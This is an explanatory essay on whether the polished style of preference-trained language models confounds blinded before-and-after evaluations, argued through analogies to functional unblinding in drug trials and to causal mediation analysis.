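# Is the recognizable style of preference-trained language models a confound or part of the training effect?

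## Comparing a language model before and after preference training

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT train their models in several rounds. One of these, preference training, uses judgments about which of two answers is better, made by people or by other language models in their place. After this training, a model is usually more useful. It also tends to write longer answers in a warmer tone, with more headings and lists, and to use certain words more often.

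Researchers often measure the effect of preference training by asking raters to compare a model's answers from before and after the training. The change in style makes the results hard to interpret, because a rater may prefer the later answer because it is more accurate, easier to read, or looks like the work of a more advanced system. Some researchers therefore try to equalize the style before comparing. Others object that the training was also supposed to improve the writing, so equalizing the style removes part of the effect researchers want to measure.

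### How preference training works

A much-used account of the procedure comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. Its main steps are these:

1. Developers gather prompts, the questions and instructions that users send, and have the starting model (the model as it stands just before preference training) write several answers to each. The model chooses its words with some randomness, so the answers differ.
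2. Raters read the answers to one prompt together and record which they prefer. OpenAI hired a team of 40 contractors and used about 33,000 prompts for this step.
3. The developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would pick.
4. They adjust the starting model, a little at a time, so that it becomes more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The result is the trained model.
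5. If they wish, they collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers and go round again.

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), leaves out the reward model and adjusts the starting model straight from the pairs.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes raters comparing answers on five- or eight-point scales, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers commonly reduce to a record of which answer won. He adds that the winning answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. The model isn't told why an answer won, so if longer answers win slightly more often, for whatever reason, the training pushes towards longer answers.

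OpenAI's team made the starting model by training GPT-3 to imitate answers that the contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. Developers call this stage supervised fine-tuning, and a model that has been through it already writes more or less like an assistant before any preference training.

### The blinded comparison and the win rate

To compare the two models, a researcher has both answer a set of prompts that neither was trained on, then shows raters the answers in pairs, without the models' names. The rater picks the better answer or, in some versions, declares a tie. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) used a typical layout, in which participants saw the conversation so far with two responses side by side. The software shuffled the order of the responses on each trial, which matters because some people tend to favor the one on the left.

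The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the trained model wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose there are 200 prompts. The trained model wins 118 comparisons, the starting model wins 62, and 20 end in ties. The win rate is then

(118 + 10) / 200 = 64%.

A rate of 50% would mean that raters had no preference overall. With only 200 prompts, chance could move the figure by about six points either way. Some researchers instead report a net win rate, which is wins minus losses. Here that is 59% minus 31%, or 28 percentage points.

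How readily raters call a tie affects the measured win rate. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how companion chatbots should use what they remember about a person, had two language models judge the same 400 blinded pairs. One called a tie in 42.3% of pairs and gave the new method a net win rate of 15.3 points, while the other called a tie in 21.3% and gave it 22.8 points. Both judges were instructed to disregard length, which was a small attempt to keep style out of the verdict.

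The closest thing to a before-and-after measure of preference training in the InstructGPT work is a 73.4% win rate against the model fine-tuned only on the contractors' written examples. Ouyang and colleagues also report a better-known 85% win rate against GPT-3, but GPT-3 had received neither kind of training, so that figure includes the effect of the written examples as well. Most of the raters belonged to the team whose judgments had trained the model. People outside that team preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the result is unlikely to have depended on the tastes of a few contractors.

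### What changes in the writing

Both sides of the dispute need to distinguish content from style. Content is what an answer asserts, recommends or computes. Style is how the answer is presented: its length, layout, tone, wording and degree of expressed confidence. The two are hard to separate in practice because a longer answer usually asserts more.

Lambert prints a pair of answers from Tülu 3, an open family of models, in which both style and content change. The prompt asks what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The starting model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose, a little under 300 words. After preference training, the model wrote about 550 words, with headings for applications and challenges and thirteen list items that each open with a bold label. Lambert judges the information in the two answers to be similar, and it broadly is, though the later answer adds a point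 on safety and drops a mention of prosthetics. The answer nearly doubled in length even though the developers had used a version of DPO designed to restrain length.

The change researchers report most often is longer answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this growth as systematic, both for DPO and for training with a reward model. On warmth, LMArena remarks in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than their predecessors. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

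Stock phrases are the easiest part of a model's style to count. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 abstracts of medical papers. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the finished version used it 51.4 times. The finished version had also been through supervised fine-tuning and safety training, so preference training does not account for the whole increase. To test whether raters could be responsible, Juzek and Ward paired abstracts of equal length and similar content, one with many of the finished model's favorite words and one with few. Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. That margin is tiny, but it adds up when a model trains on many thousands of pairs. When the abstract contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of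 the time, perhaps because readers had begun to notice the word.

A more recent case is the phrase "rather than". In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found it seven times as often in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019, and even more often in papers they had GPT models write. The raters behind open preference datasets favor the construction, and so do open reward models. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues conjecture that preference training caused the rise.

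Training does not always add formatting. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, compared the raw and finished versions of one Llama model on ten essay topics and found that headings, bullets and other such marks fell from 28 in the raw version to 5 in the finished one, though this is a small sample from a single model family. Some of the recognizable style also arrives before preference training begins. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) measured how predictable a model's stories were to an unrelated model at each stage of training, and nearly all the change came with supervised fine-tuning. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) denies that alignment training makes the style any more extreme, because in four pairs of raw and finished models, both versions diverged from ordinary text about equally. Four pairs are too few to establish that there is no effect, but researchers should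 still measure a stylistic habit in the starting model before attributing it to preference training.

Where the style does change, raters can recognize the trained model, meaning they correctly infer from the text alone which model wrote an answer, even with the names removed. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program over continuations of the same human-written openings, all of similar length. It flagged 98.5% of the finished models' texts as machine-written and 9.2% of the raw models' texts. Human raters in a before-and-after comparison may do much worse, because they aren't detection software and because a starting model differs less from a finished one than a raw model does. But their task is also easier, since they only need to say which of two answers looks more like a polished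 assistant's. Medical researchers call the same problem functional unblinding, where patients work out from the side effects that they got the drug.

### Confounders and mediators

In statistics, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them vary together even if neither causes the other. For example, traffic is slow on days when many people carry umbrellas, because rain slows cars and leads people to carry umbrellas. Anyone who compares only rainy days with each other will correctly find that umbrellas don't affect traffic.

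A mediator is something that a cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. For example, road salt prevents accidents by melting ice, so the ice is a mediator. If we compare salted and unsalted roads only where the ice is equally thick, salt will seem nearly useless, because we have excluded the effect of melting. Statisticians call the effect that remains with the ice held fixed the controlled direct effect, as distinct from the total effect. It is good practice to hold a confounder constant, but holding a mediator constant doesn't measure the total effect, which is what most people would want to know about salt.

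### Two views of style

On one view, style is a confound in these comparisons. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine one model that gives correct but terse answers and another that is less accurate but writes long, flowery, well-formatted ones. If voters prefer the second model, users can't tell from the ranking that the first is more accurate. Li et al. adjusted the site's actual rankings for length and formatting, which moved GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

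Other evidence also suggests that raters are easily impressed. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models, and report a "concerning bias" in how these judges rated answers with factual errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training conversational models for public use, compares the length, formatting and emoji of winning and losing answers and checks them again after each stage of training, so that the model does not learn to win through appearance. Because these developers are trying to keep such a style out, it is hard to call it the intended result of their training.

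Another worry is that a rater who has guessed which answer comes from the trained model may credit it with whatever she expects of such models. Her vote then reflects their reputation, and she would have voted the same way if the content had been slightly worse.

On the other view, style is part of the training effect. Raters chose between whole answers, and the training had no other information about what made an answer good. If raters favored numbered steps and a friendly tone, the model learned what it was trained to learn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the preference stage as "largely about style of language", and Lambert argues there against the phrase "just style". He says that style is bound up with what the information is, and that if the training only makes a model more fun to use, "that is delivered value". A cook with flour on both hands can follow six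 numbered steps more easily than the same recipe in one dense paragraph. Putting both versions into the same paragraph form before comparing them would hide a real improvement.

Proponents of both views qualify them. Lambert accepts that many developers took chattiness much too far and published scores that meant little. Li and colleagues call length a confounding variable but concede that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. They point out that an answer that reasons step by step may be both longer and better because of the reasoning. Raters' preference for a style also doesn't establish that other readers want it. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that a rater who sees one answer gives credit for a phrase that becomes tiresome only over a whole text, and Juzek and Ward note that the workers who supply the judgments may not share the tastes of the model's users.

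Suppose the invented win rate of 64% fell to 55% once both answers had the same length, layout and tone. Someone who considers style a confound would credit preference training with only the 55% and call the other nine points bias, while someone who considers style part of the product would credit training with the full 64%. They could agree about every vote and still disagree about which number is the effect of preference training.

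## Drug side effects that reveal who received the treatment

Medical researchers have argued for decades about a similar problem in placebo-controlled trials. Some patients take the drug and others take a dummy pill, and ideally nobody knows who took which until the trial is over. Researchers call this blinding. Functional unblinding happens when a side effect reveals who took the drug, much as headings and bullet points can reveal that a response came from a preference-trained model.

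### How a side effect can improve a result

Suppose a new antidepressant dries the mouth and has no other effect. It could still beat the dummy pill:

1. A patient on the drug notices that her mouth is dry.
2. The consent form listed dry mouth as a side effect, so she concludes that she is on the real drug.
3. She becomes more hopeful about recovering.
4. The hope lifts her mood, or at least leads her to describe it more favorably, and her depression score improves.

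Patients on the placebo may notice that their mouths feel normal, conclude that they didn't get the drug, and lose hope. The two groups then score differently, even though the drug did nothing for depression.

One experiment tested these steps without using a drug. Researchers told volunteers that they would receive nasal sprays, each with a 50% chance of containing the painkiller fentanyl, and that fentanyl could make the nose burn. Instead, one spray contained a little capsaicin, the substance that makes chilies hot, and the others contained only salt water. After each spray, the researchers applied painful heat to the skin and asked the volunteers to rate it from 0 to 100. They secretly lowered the heat after the first spray so the later sprays would seem to work.

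The analysis covered 77 healthy people. At the same temperature, they rated the pain at 26.2 on average after the capsaicin spray and 30.2 after salt water. About 95% believed the burning capsaicin spray contained fentanyl, while 17% believed the salt water did.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen group the truth and let the others go on believing in the fentanyl. Everyone still felt the burning, but only those who still believed reported less pain after it. This suggests that the burning relieved pain through belief rather than by distracting people from the heat. The evidence for this second result is weaker (p = 0.04), and the two groups no longer differed when the volunteers came back a week later. By then, the people who knew the truth had started to expect relief again. An effect of four points out of 100 is also small, though many prescription drugs have small effects too.

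### Guessing from side effects and guessing from benefit

Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, contrast two patients who correctly guess that they are taking the real antidepressant. One guesses because her mouth is dry, and then starts to feel better. The other guesses because she already feels much better. The first guess threatens the trial because hope may have caused the improvement. The second doesn't, or not in the same way, because the improvement came before the guess.

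In a trial of vitamin C for colds, the vitamin tasted sour and the placebo tasted sweet, so some participants could tell which they were taking. Vitamin C appeared to work, but the researchers found no benefit among the participants who had remained blinded. Webster and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with zinc. It seemed to shorten colds in a trial where it caused more side effects than the placebo, but not in a trial where the blinding held.

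The distinction is less clear in practice. In *Mechanisms of Perceived Treatment Assignment and Subsequent Expectancy Effects*, Laferton, Vijapura and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed a 12-week depression trial with data on 166 patients' guesses about their treatment. Patients took escitalopram (a common antidepressant), a supplement called SAMe, or a placebo, and the three groups improved by similar amounts. At week 6, patients who had improved more were more likely to think they were on an active treatment, while side effects made no detectable difference to their guesses. That belief predicted further improvement by week 12, but their actual treatment did not.

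A patient may get better by chance, credit the drug, and improve further because she now believes in it. Her improvement can lead her to guess that she received the drug and raise the same hope as a side effect such as dry mouth would. This will bias the comparison if more patients in one group than in the other believe they received the drug.

A rater can also recognize a language model in either way. She may think an answer comes from the trained model because it is correct and the other is not, which does no harm if she would have voted for the correct answer anyway. Or she may notice bold headings, think of the assistants she knows, and give the answer more credit than its content deserves. These cases are hard to separate when a rater notices the headings and also finds them useful, because the headings are then both a side effect that reveals the model, like a drug's dry mouth, and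 part of the benefit.

### The dispute over reporting failed blinding

Researchers can test whether blinding succeeded by asking patients which treatment they think they had. In 2001 the CONSORT statement, a set of guidelines for reporting trials, recommended that researchers report whether the blinding had succeeded. The 2010 version dropped the recommendation. The CONSORT group reasoned that patients on an effective drug will often guess correctly because they feel better, so many correct guesses may mean only that the drug works. *Why Most Sugar Pills Are Not Placebos* (Holman, 2015) quotes and disputes the group's claim that interpreting such a test is "dubious, if not impossible".

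Webster and colleagues trace the argument to the physician David Sackett and his example of a stroke-prevention trial. The doctors in that trial suspected that sulfinpyrazone would work better than aspirin. When they had to guess which drug each patient was taking, they assumed that the patients who were doing well were on sulfinpyrazone. In fact, aspirin was more effective. Their guesses reflected their hunch and the patients' progress, and so were weak evidence of whether the blinding had failed. The statistician Stephen Senn went further and argued that in a successful trial, the drug's benefits ought to unblind patients by the end.

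Webster and colleagues accept these examples but not the conclusion. Even mistaken hunches can bias a trial if they are more common in one group, and researchers can't find that out without asking. They recommend that researchers also ask people why they made their guess, which would help distinguish guesses based on side effects, such as a dry mouth, from guesses based on recovery. They concede that asking too early could make participants suspicious and so cause the unblinding it was meant to detect. They cite estimates that only between 2% and 24% of trials currently report guesses.

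Holman thinks statistics can often identify the reason for the guesses. He imagines a society that treats a disorder by rubbing patients with sandstone. A healer runs a trial with amethyst as the placebo, and the sandstone group does better. But only sandstone scratches the skin, so patients with scratches know they had the real treatment and recover because they expect to. Holman calls this the sandstone effect.

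He then looks for it in a US National Institute of Mental Health trial of imipramine, an older antidepressant. Of the 27 patients on imipramine who gave a guess, 26 thought they were on the drug, while patients on placebo guessed at about chance. Side effects predicted the guesses, but improvement did not. Patients on imipramine improved more than patients on placebo, by 0.318 on the symptom checklist. After Holman adjusted for what patients believed, the difference shrank to 0.122, which chance could easily explain.

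Holman concludes that, once properly analyzed, the trial gave no evidence that the drug worked. This conclusion is right but limited, because the regressions covered fewer than 40 patients and the adjusted estimate is so imprecise that the true value could be as large as the original difference. The analysis also depends on why patients guessed as they did. If some had guessed from their improvement, adjusting for belief would have removed part of the drug's real effect.

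Researchers who compare language models could also ask raters to guess which answer came from the trained model, but they would face Sackett's problem. A rater who has just voted for answer A, and who assumes that training improves models, will probably guess that A came from the trained model. Her guess is then poor evidence of whether she recognized the style. Asking before the vote would avoid this, but would also prompt her to look for clues. Asking for her reasons, as Webster and colleagues suggest, seems the most useful option, although raters may not know which features of an answer led to their guess.

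### Adding the side effect or removing it

Drug researchers have also tried to prevent functional unblinding. They can either cause the side effect in the control group too or stop the treated group from noticing it.

An active placebo contains something that imitates the drug's side effects but shouldn't treat the disease. Laferton and colleagues note that trials of drugs for pain and depression have found smaller differences between drug and placebo when the placebo was active. We would expect this if side effects had been inflating the results, though trials with active placebos may also differ from the others in other ways.

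The large AIM-HIGH trial applied the idea to niacin, a vitamin that doctors gave in high doses to improve cholesterol levels. Such doses make the skin flush and itch. In an earlier trial with an ordinary placebo, 69% of patients on niacin reported flushing, against 13% on placebo. The AIM-HIGH researchers therefore put 50 milligrams of fast-acting niacin into each placebo tablet, enough to cause flushing but too little to affect cholesterol. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, this kept staff and participants from telling who was on the treatment.

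The placebo reproduced the flushing. *Evaluating the Effects of Therapy Masking* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2015) reports that 91% of the placebo group and 88% of the niacin group experienced it. At the end of the trial, 60% of the niacin group and 55% of the placebo group thought they were on niacin, and many of the others did not know. Bang's blinding index, the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong guesses within one group, was 0.53 in the niacin group and −0.45 in the placebo group. Both values are far from zero, the value for random guessing. A difference in belief between the groups would bias the result, but their beliefs were similar. Participants guessed only after hearing that niacin had failed to prevent heart attacks and strokes, so their guesses may not reflect what they believed during the trial.

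The ingredient added to an active placebo may do more than imitate a side effect. Researchers once used olive oil as a placebo in trials of cholesterol drugs, before anyone knew that olive oil lowers cholesterol. That made the drugs look less effective than they were. The placebo in trials of the flu drug oseltamivir contained an ingredient presumably added to match the drug's bitter taste. That ingredient can also upset the stomach, so it probably hid some of the drug's own stomach problems. MDedge, a medical news site, carried a similar complaint about the AIM-HIGH trial. Patients in the placebo group received a little niacin and tended to receive more of other cholesterol drugs, so the trial didn't directly compare niacin with no niacin.

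The second remedy is to keep patients from experiencing the side effects. Ketamine, an anesthetic that some doctors also use for depression, makes people feel detached from their bodies and surroundings, so they can almost always tell it from salt water. In *Trial of Ketamine Masked by Surgical Anesthesia in Depressed Patients*, Lii, Smith and colleagues recruited 40 people with major depression who were about to have routine surgery. While the patients were unconscious, half received ketamine and half received salt water.

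Stanford Medicine (2023) reports that depression scores in both groups fell by about half within a day and stayed near that level for two weeks. Boris Heifets, the senior researcher, was surprised because some patients in the placebo group had told the team the treatment changed their lives.

Hope is only one possible explanation for this result. The anesthetics may have interfered with ketamine, or the surgery and the care around it may have helped everyone so much that ketamine had little left to add. Ketamine may also need a conscious patient. The Hospitalist notes that the researchers couldn't determine how much patients' expectations contributed because they didn't measure them before assigning the treatments. Bai suggests in *Does Drug Effect or Power of Belief Explain Ketamine's Antidepressant Effect?* that the psychedelic experience may not be crucial to ketamine's benefits. But ketamine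 did no better than salt water here, so the trial cannot establish that ketamine has a specific benefit without the experience.

Both remedies have counterparts for language models. A researcher can rewrite the starting model's answers with the headings, length and friendly tone of the trained model, which is like adding niacin to the placebo. Or she can reduce the trained model's answers to plain prose, which is like giving ketamine to an unconscious patient. These methods have the same weaknesses as the medical ones. If the rewriting adds numbered steps that make a recipe easier to follow, the control has received some of the benefit, as it did with the olive oil. And if the plain version does no better than the starting model's answer, the researcher won't know whether training improved only appearances or she removed something readers need.

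### When the experience may be the therapy

Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, are the hardest case. A strong dose changes perception for hours, so almost everyone who takes one can tell. Many developers of these treatments also believe that the experience itself helps patients, perhaps by letting them look at their lives differently. If they are right, a placebo that reproduced the experience would reproduce the treatment, and removing the experience from the drug would change the treatment.

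Researchers can try giving the control group a drug that also has noticeable effects. *Serial Ketamine Infusions as Adjunctive Therapy to Inpatient Care for Depression* describes a Dublin trial that compared ketamine with midazolam, a sedative. Patients on midazolam feel that they have taken something. But midazolam's sedation feels different from ketamine's detachment, and a patient who knows what to expect from ketamine may still tell them apart.

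Some psychiatrists think critics make too much of unblinding. They point out that higher doses of ordinary antidepressants cause many more noticeable side effects but work only slightly better, if at all. If unblinding were the main reason for the benefit, they argue, the doses with the most noticeable side effects should also look the most effective. This is a good argument against the claim that unblinding explains the whole benefit, but it's weaker against the claim that it explains part of it, because a patient who is already sure she is on the drug won't become much surer when her mouth gets drier.

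In August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to approve MDMA (ecstasy) as part of a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked the manufacturer for another large trial. The agency's reviewers and outside advisers had worried that nearly all patients could tell whether they had taken MDMA. They also had other concerns, including gaps in the safety data, so the decision does not show that functional unblinding alone would have prevented approval.

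Someone who thinks style is part of the training effect could make much the same argument about layout and tone. If preference training helps readers by making answers clearer, a control whose answers are equally clear has already received the treatment. This argument depends on whether the style helps readers, just as the case for psychedelics depends on whether the experience helps patients. People liking the style or the experience doesn't show that it helps them.

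### Characteristic and incidental features

In 1986, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum offered a way to state this disagreement. As Holman explains it, Grünbaum started from the point that whether a treatment is a placebo depends on the disorder. Sugar is a placebo for depression but a real treatment for low blood sugar. Whether a treatment is a placebo also depends on a theory of how it works. The theory divides the treatment into characteristic features, which are supposed to produce the improvement, and incidental features, which are not. For an antidepressant pill, the chemical is characteristic and the color is incidental.

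Holman uses a trial of knee surgery for arthritis to show that the right control depends on the theory of how the treatment works. Surgeons made cuts in every patient's knee. They did nothing more in one group, also rinsed out the joint in a second, and both rinsed the joint and removed damaged tissue in a third. If a surgeon believes the benefit comes from removing tissue, the rinse is incidental and the second group is the right control. A surgeon who believes in the rinse would count the second group as treated and use the first as the control. The three groups did equally well.

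Holman adds that surgeons can't pick whichever theory they like, because a feature is characteristic only if it helps independently of what patients expect, and a trial can test that.

In these terms, people who consider style a confound treat content as the characteristic feature of a trained model's answer and style as incidental, while their opponents count style as characteristic too. Researchers can test part of this disagreement in the way Holman describes, by measuring whether people follow numbered steps more accurately. But the surgeons agreed on what they were trying to cure. The two sides of the style dispute may not agree on their aim, because one wants to know whether the model has become more accurate and the other whether it has become more helpful overall. Numbered steps could be incidental to accuracy but characteristic of helpfulness, and no experiment will settle which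 of the two a researcher should care about.

### How much does failed blinding matter?

If knowing the treatment strongly affected results, unblinded trials should show larger benefits than blinded ones. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, using 142 collections of trials that each included both kinds. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, so a smaller number means a more effective treatment. They divided the odds ratio from the unblinded trials by the one from the blinded trials to get a ratio of odds ratios. For example, if the odds ratio is 0.72 in the unblinded trials and 0.80 in the blinded ones, the ratio is 0.90, which means the treatment looks better in the unblinded trials.

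The ratio comparing double-blind trials with those that were not was 1.02, with a plausible range from 0.90 to 1.13, so blinding made no detectable difference on average. For outcomes that patients reported themselves, where belief should matter most, the ratio comparing trials with and without blinded patients was 0.91. Its plausible range was 0.61 to 1.34, which is compatible with a large bias or with none.

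The researchers found this surprising and did not recommend giving up blinding. Trials with and without blinding differ in other ways, which may have hidden an effect. Some of the blinded trials had probably lost their blinding, which would make the two groups look more alike. The study therefore provides little evidence about functional unblinding, because it would still count a trial as blinded if patients had guessed their treatment from side effects.

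Moustgaard and colleagues also describe studies that avoid most of these difficulties by comparing blinded and unblinded conditions within a single trial. When blinded and unblinded assessors judged outcomes in the same trials, the unblinded ones exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average if the outcome was subjective. Twelve trials, mostly relevant to complementary medicine, randomly assigned patients to blinded and unblinded parts. In these, lack of blinding exaggerated patient-reported effects by about half a standard deviation. Such trials are rare and may not be typical, but they are better evidence that belief can matter a lot in some settings.

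For a particular drug, we can also ask how strong the effect of unblinding would have to be. Wolters and Labrecque (2024), in *Potential impact of unblinding on observed treatment effects in Alzheimer's disease trials*, did this for three antibodies that can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain. Patients with these side effects often needed extra scans, which gave the treatment away. If the drug itself did nothing, then

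effect of unblinding needed = difference between drug and placebo / difference in side-effect rates.

Patients on lecanemab declined by 0.45 points less than patients on placebo, and 21.5% of them had the side effect, compared with 9.5% on placebo. For unblinding to explain the whole difference, patients who learned they were on the drug would have to decline by 0.45 / (0.215 − 0.095), or about 3.8 points, less as a result. That is more than twice the decline in the placebo group, which was 1.66 points over 18 months. For aducanumab, which caused the side effect much more often, 1.1 points would be enough. Wolters and Labrecque conclude that unblinding is unlikely to explain all of the benefit of lecanemab or donanemab, the third drug, but could explain a substantial share of the benefit of all three. They assume that everyone with the side effect learned their treatment and that nobody else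 did. This is a simplification, since many patients on lecanemab also reacted to the infusion, which could have revealed their treatment too.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. Take the invented win rate of 64%, which is 14 points above an even split, and suppose that content and style affect votes only by revealing the model. If raters recognized the trained model in 80% of comparisons, recognition would have to raise its chance of winning those comparisons by 14 / 0.8, or 17.5 points. If they recognized it in only 20%, recognition would have to add 70 points, which is impossible when the chance starts at 50%. So recognition can explain a model's whole advantage only if raters recognize the model often, which may well happen because many trained models have a conspicuous style.

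### Where the analogy fails

The medical papers did not study language models, so applying their lessons here requires an argument. One difference is that a patient's belief can change the outcome a trial measures, while a rater's belief can't change the answer she is rating. If hope lifts a depressed patient's mood, she is less depressed, and she may not care whether the drug or the hope did it. But a wrong dosage in an answer is still wrong if the rater thinks a famous model wrote it.

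This makes the rater more like an assessor who scores other people's symptoms than like a patient, so the 36% exaggeration among unblinded assessors is probably the more relevant warning. The rater is more like a patient if the researcher wants to know how much people enjoy an answer. A reader who expects a good answer may enjoy it more, and that enjoyment is as real as the patient's better mood.

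Style also differs from these side effects in that it can affect the outcome directly. Flushing does nothing for the heart, and the burning in the nasal-spray experiment seems to have relieved pain only through belief. Style can affect a rater through belief too, but a clear layout is also easier to read whoever wrote it. An objection to the influence of a model's reputation is not by itself a reason to object to the influence of a clear layout. But both remedies from medicine act on the style itself, so they remove both influences.

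Every text has some style, whereas a patient can take a drug without flushing. Plain paragraphs are also a style, and some readers will find them dull or hard to follow. Raters might also learn to associate them with older models. A researcher who strips the formatting from both answers is therefore choosing a style for them, and the result may depend on that choice.

Holman's account of placebos suggests a way to avoid some of this. He allows a control that lacks the drug's side effects, as long as patients in both groups believe the same thing about what they are taking. For language models, a researcher could keep the answers fixed and vary only what raters believe, for instance by randomly labeling the answers "older model" and "newer model". If the labels change many votes, the reputation of trained models is probably inflating the win rate. If they change few, raters who prefer the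 trained model's style are more likely responding to the style itself, though some may ignore the labels because they trust their own guess about which model wrote each answer.

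## The causal paths from preference training to a rater's verdict

Preference training can change a rater's verdict in at least three ways:

1. The content path: training changes what the answer says, and the rater judges the new content. For example, the trained model gives the right dose of a medicine where the starting model gave a wrong one.
2. The readability path: training changes the style, and the new style makes the answer easier or more pleasant to read. The dose now has its own numbered step instead of sitting in the middle of a paragraph.
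3. The recognition path: training changes the style, and the style reveals which model wrote the answer. The rater expects more of a trained model, so she gives the same advice a higher score.

The paths can overlap, because good content can also convince a rater that she is reading the trained model, just as recovering can convince a patient that she got the real drug.

Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking*, distinguish which treatment a patient believes she is getting from what she hopes it will do. If two vitamin E supplements seem equally promising, it doesn't matter much whether patients know which one they are taking. Likewise, recognizing a model biases a rater only if the rater expects one of the models to be better.

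### Why style is a mediator in a before-and-after comparison

A confounder has to cause both the treatment and the outcome. Here the treatment is preference training, and the style of the answers can't have caused it, because the models wrote those answers afterwards. Training changes the style and the style changes the verdict, so style is a mediator.

The test setup can still introduce real confounders. For example, if one team tests the starting model with a strict word limit and another tests the trained model without one, the choice of team determines both which model the raters see and how long its answers can be. If the same team gives both models the same prompts and settings, training is the only systematic difference between them.

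Loewinger and colleagues make this argument about psychedelic drug trials, which other researchers had called "likely confounded by de-blinding". They reply that random assignment leaves no common cause of treatment and outcome, so the trial correctly estimates the drug's average effect even if every patient knows what she took. Some of that effect may come through patients' hope, and a critic may not want to count that part, but that is an objection about mediation, not confounding.

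Loewinger and colleagues ask whether hope is a "nuisance" or a "mechanism". Someone who considers it a nuisance will want to see the drug work when hopes are equal in both groups, while someone who considers it part of how the drug works will want evidence that the benefits of hope last. They argue that both people need to know the effects of the drug and of hope, separately and together.

The same two questions apply to style. We need to know how much the training helps when style is equal if style is a nuisance, and whether its benefits last if it is a mechanism, for instance whether readers still like headings in the hundredth answer they read. Someone could also count readability as a mechanism and recognition as a nuisance. Giving both answers the same style doesn't help in that case, because it blocks both paths.

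Calling style a mediator therefore doesn't settle whether to hold it constant. It does mean that the raw win rate, the invented 64% from earlier, estimates the training's effect on raters' verdicts through all paths combined, without any correction for style.

### When style really is a confounder

Many people who call style a confounder are comparing models from different companies. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences between models, includes a "confounder analysis" of length, headers, lists, bold text and citations. Models from different companies differ in much more than preference training. In a study of whether larger models give better answers, for example, the developer's budget may affect both size and style. A rich developer can afford a larger model and more work on the layout of its answers, so a preference for the layout could look like an effect of size.

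Style is also a confounder when the treatment is content and the score is supposed to measure content alone. Suppose a researcher asks how much improving an answer's content raises its score. Preference training changes both content and style, so answers with better content also tend to have the trained style, and raters may be rewarding the style. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) treats style as a confounder. It describes an answer as a combination of content and style, says that style "should not be the basis on which the answer is rated", and proposes reweighting the ratings to remove style's influence.

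So the same style can mediate the effect of training on a rater's verdict and confound the effect of content. People who disagree about whether style is a confound may be asking about different treatments.

Votes alone can't show how much of style's apparent influence is bias. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analyzed 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, a government-run site where people compare two anonymous models. Models that used more bold text, lists and headers tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Formatting may sway voters, or stronger models may also organize their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed could separate these explanations.

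### The total effect and the controlled direct effect

An estimand is the exact quantity a study is designed to estimate. Stensrud and Dukes (2021), in *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events*, argue that researchers should first state their question in plain English and then choose the estimand that formalizes it.

Let Y be a rater's score for an answer, with a = 1 for the trained model and a = 0 for the starting model. E stands for the average over prompts and raters. The total effect is

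E[Y(a=1)] − E[Y(a=0)].

The total effect of preference training is the average score if the trained model answers every prompt, minus the average if the starting model does. It includes all three paths. To estimate it, we need to assume that the two sets of answers differ only because of the training, and that the prompts and raters resemble the ones we care about. We don't need to know how style affects the score.

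The total effect can hide a large benefit. Loewinger and colleagues simulated a chlamydia vaccine that halves the risk of infection at each exposure. Students who caught the disease became more cautious, and since more unvaccinated students caught it, the vaccinated students took more risks. This shrank the difference in infections between the two groups, even though the vaccine still halved the risk at each exposure. Preference training could likewise improve the content while adding a flowery style that readers dislike, and the total effect would then be smaller than the improvement in content.

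The controlled direct effect avoids this by setting the mediator to the same value in both groups:

E[Y(a=1,s) − Y(a=0,s)].

Here s is a style that the researcher chooses, such as 200 words of plain prose. The formula compares the trained model's answers with the starting model's answers when both are in that style. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, note that each value of the mediator has its own controlled direct effect.

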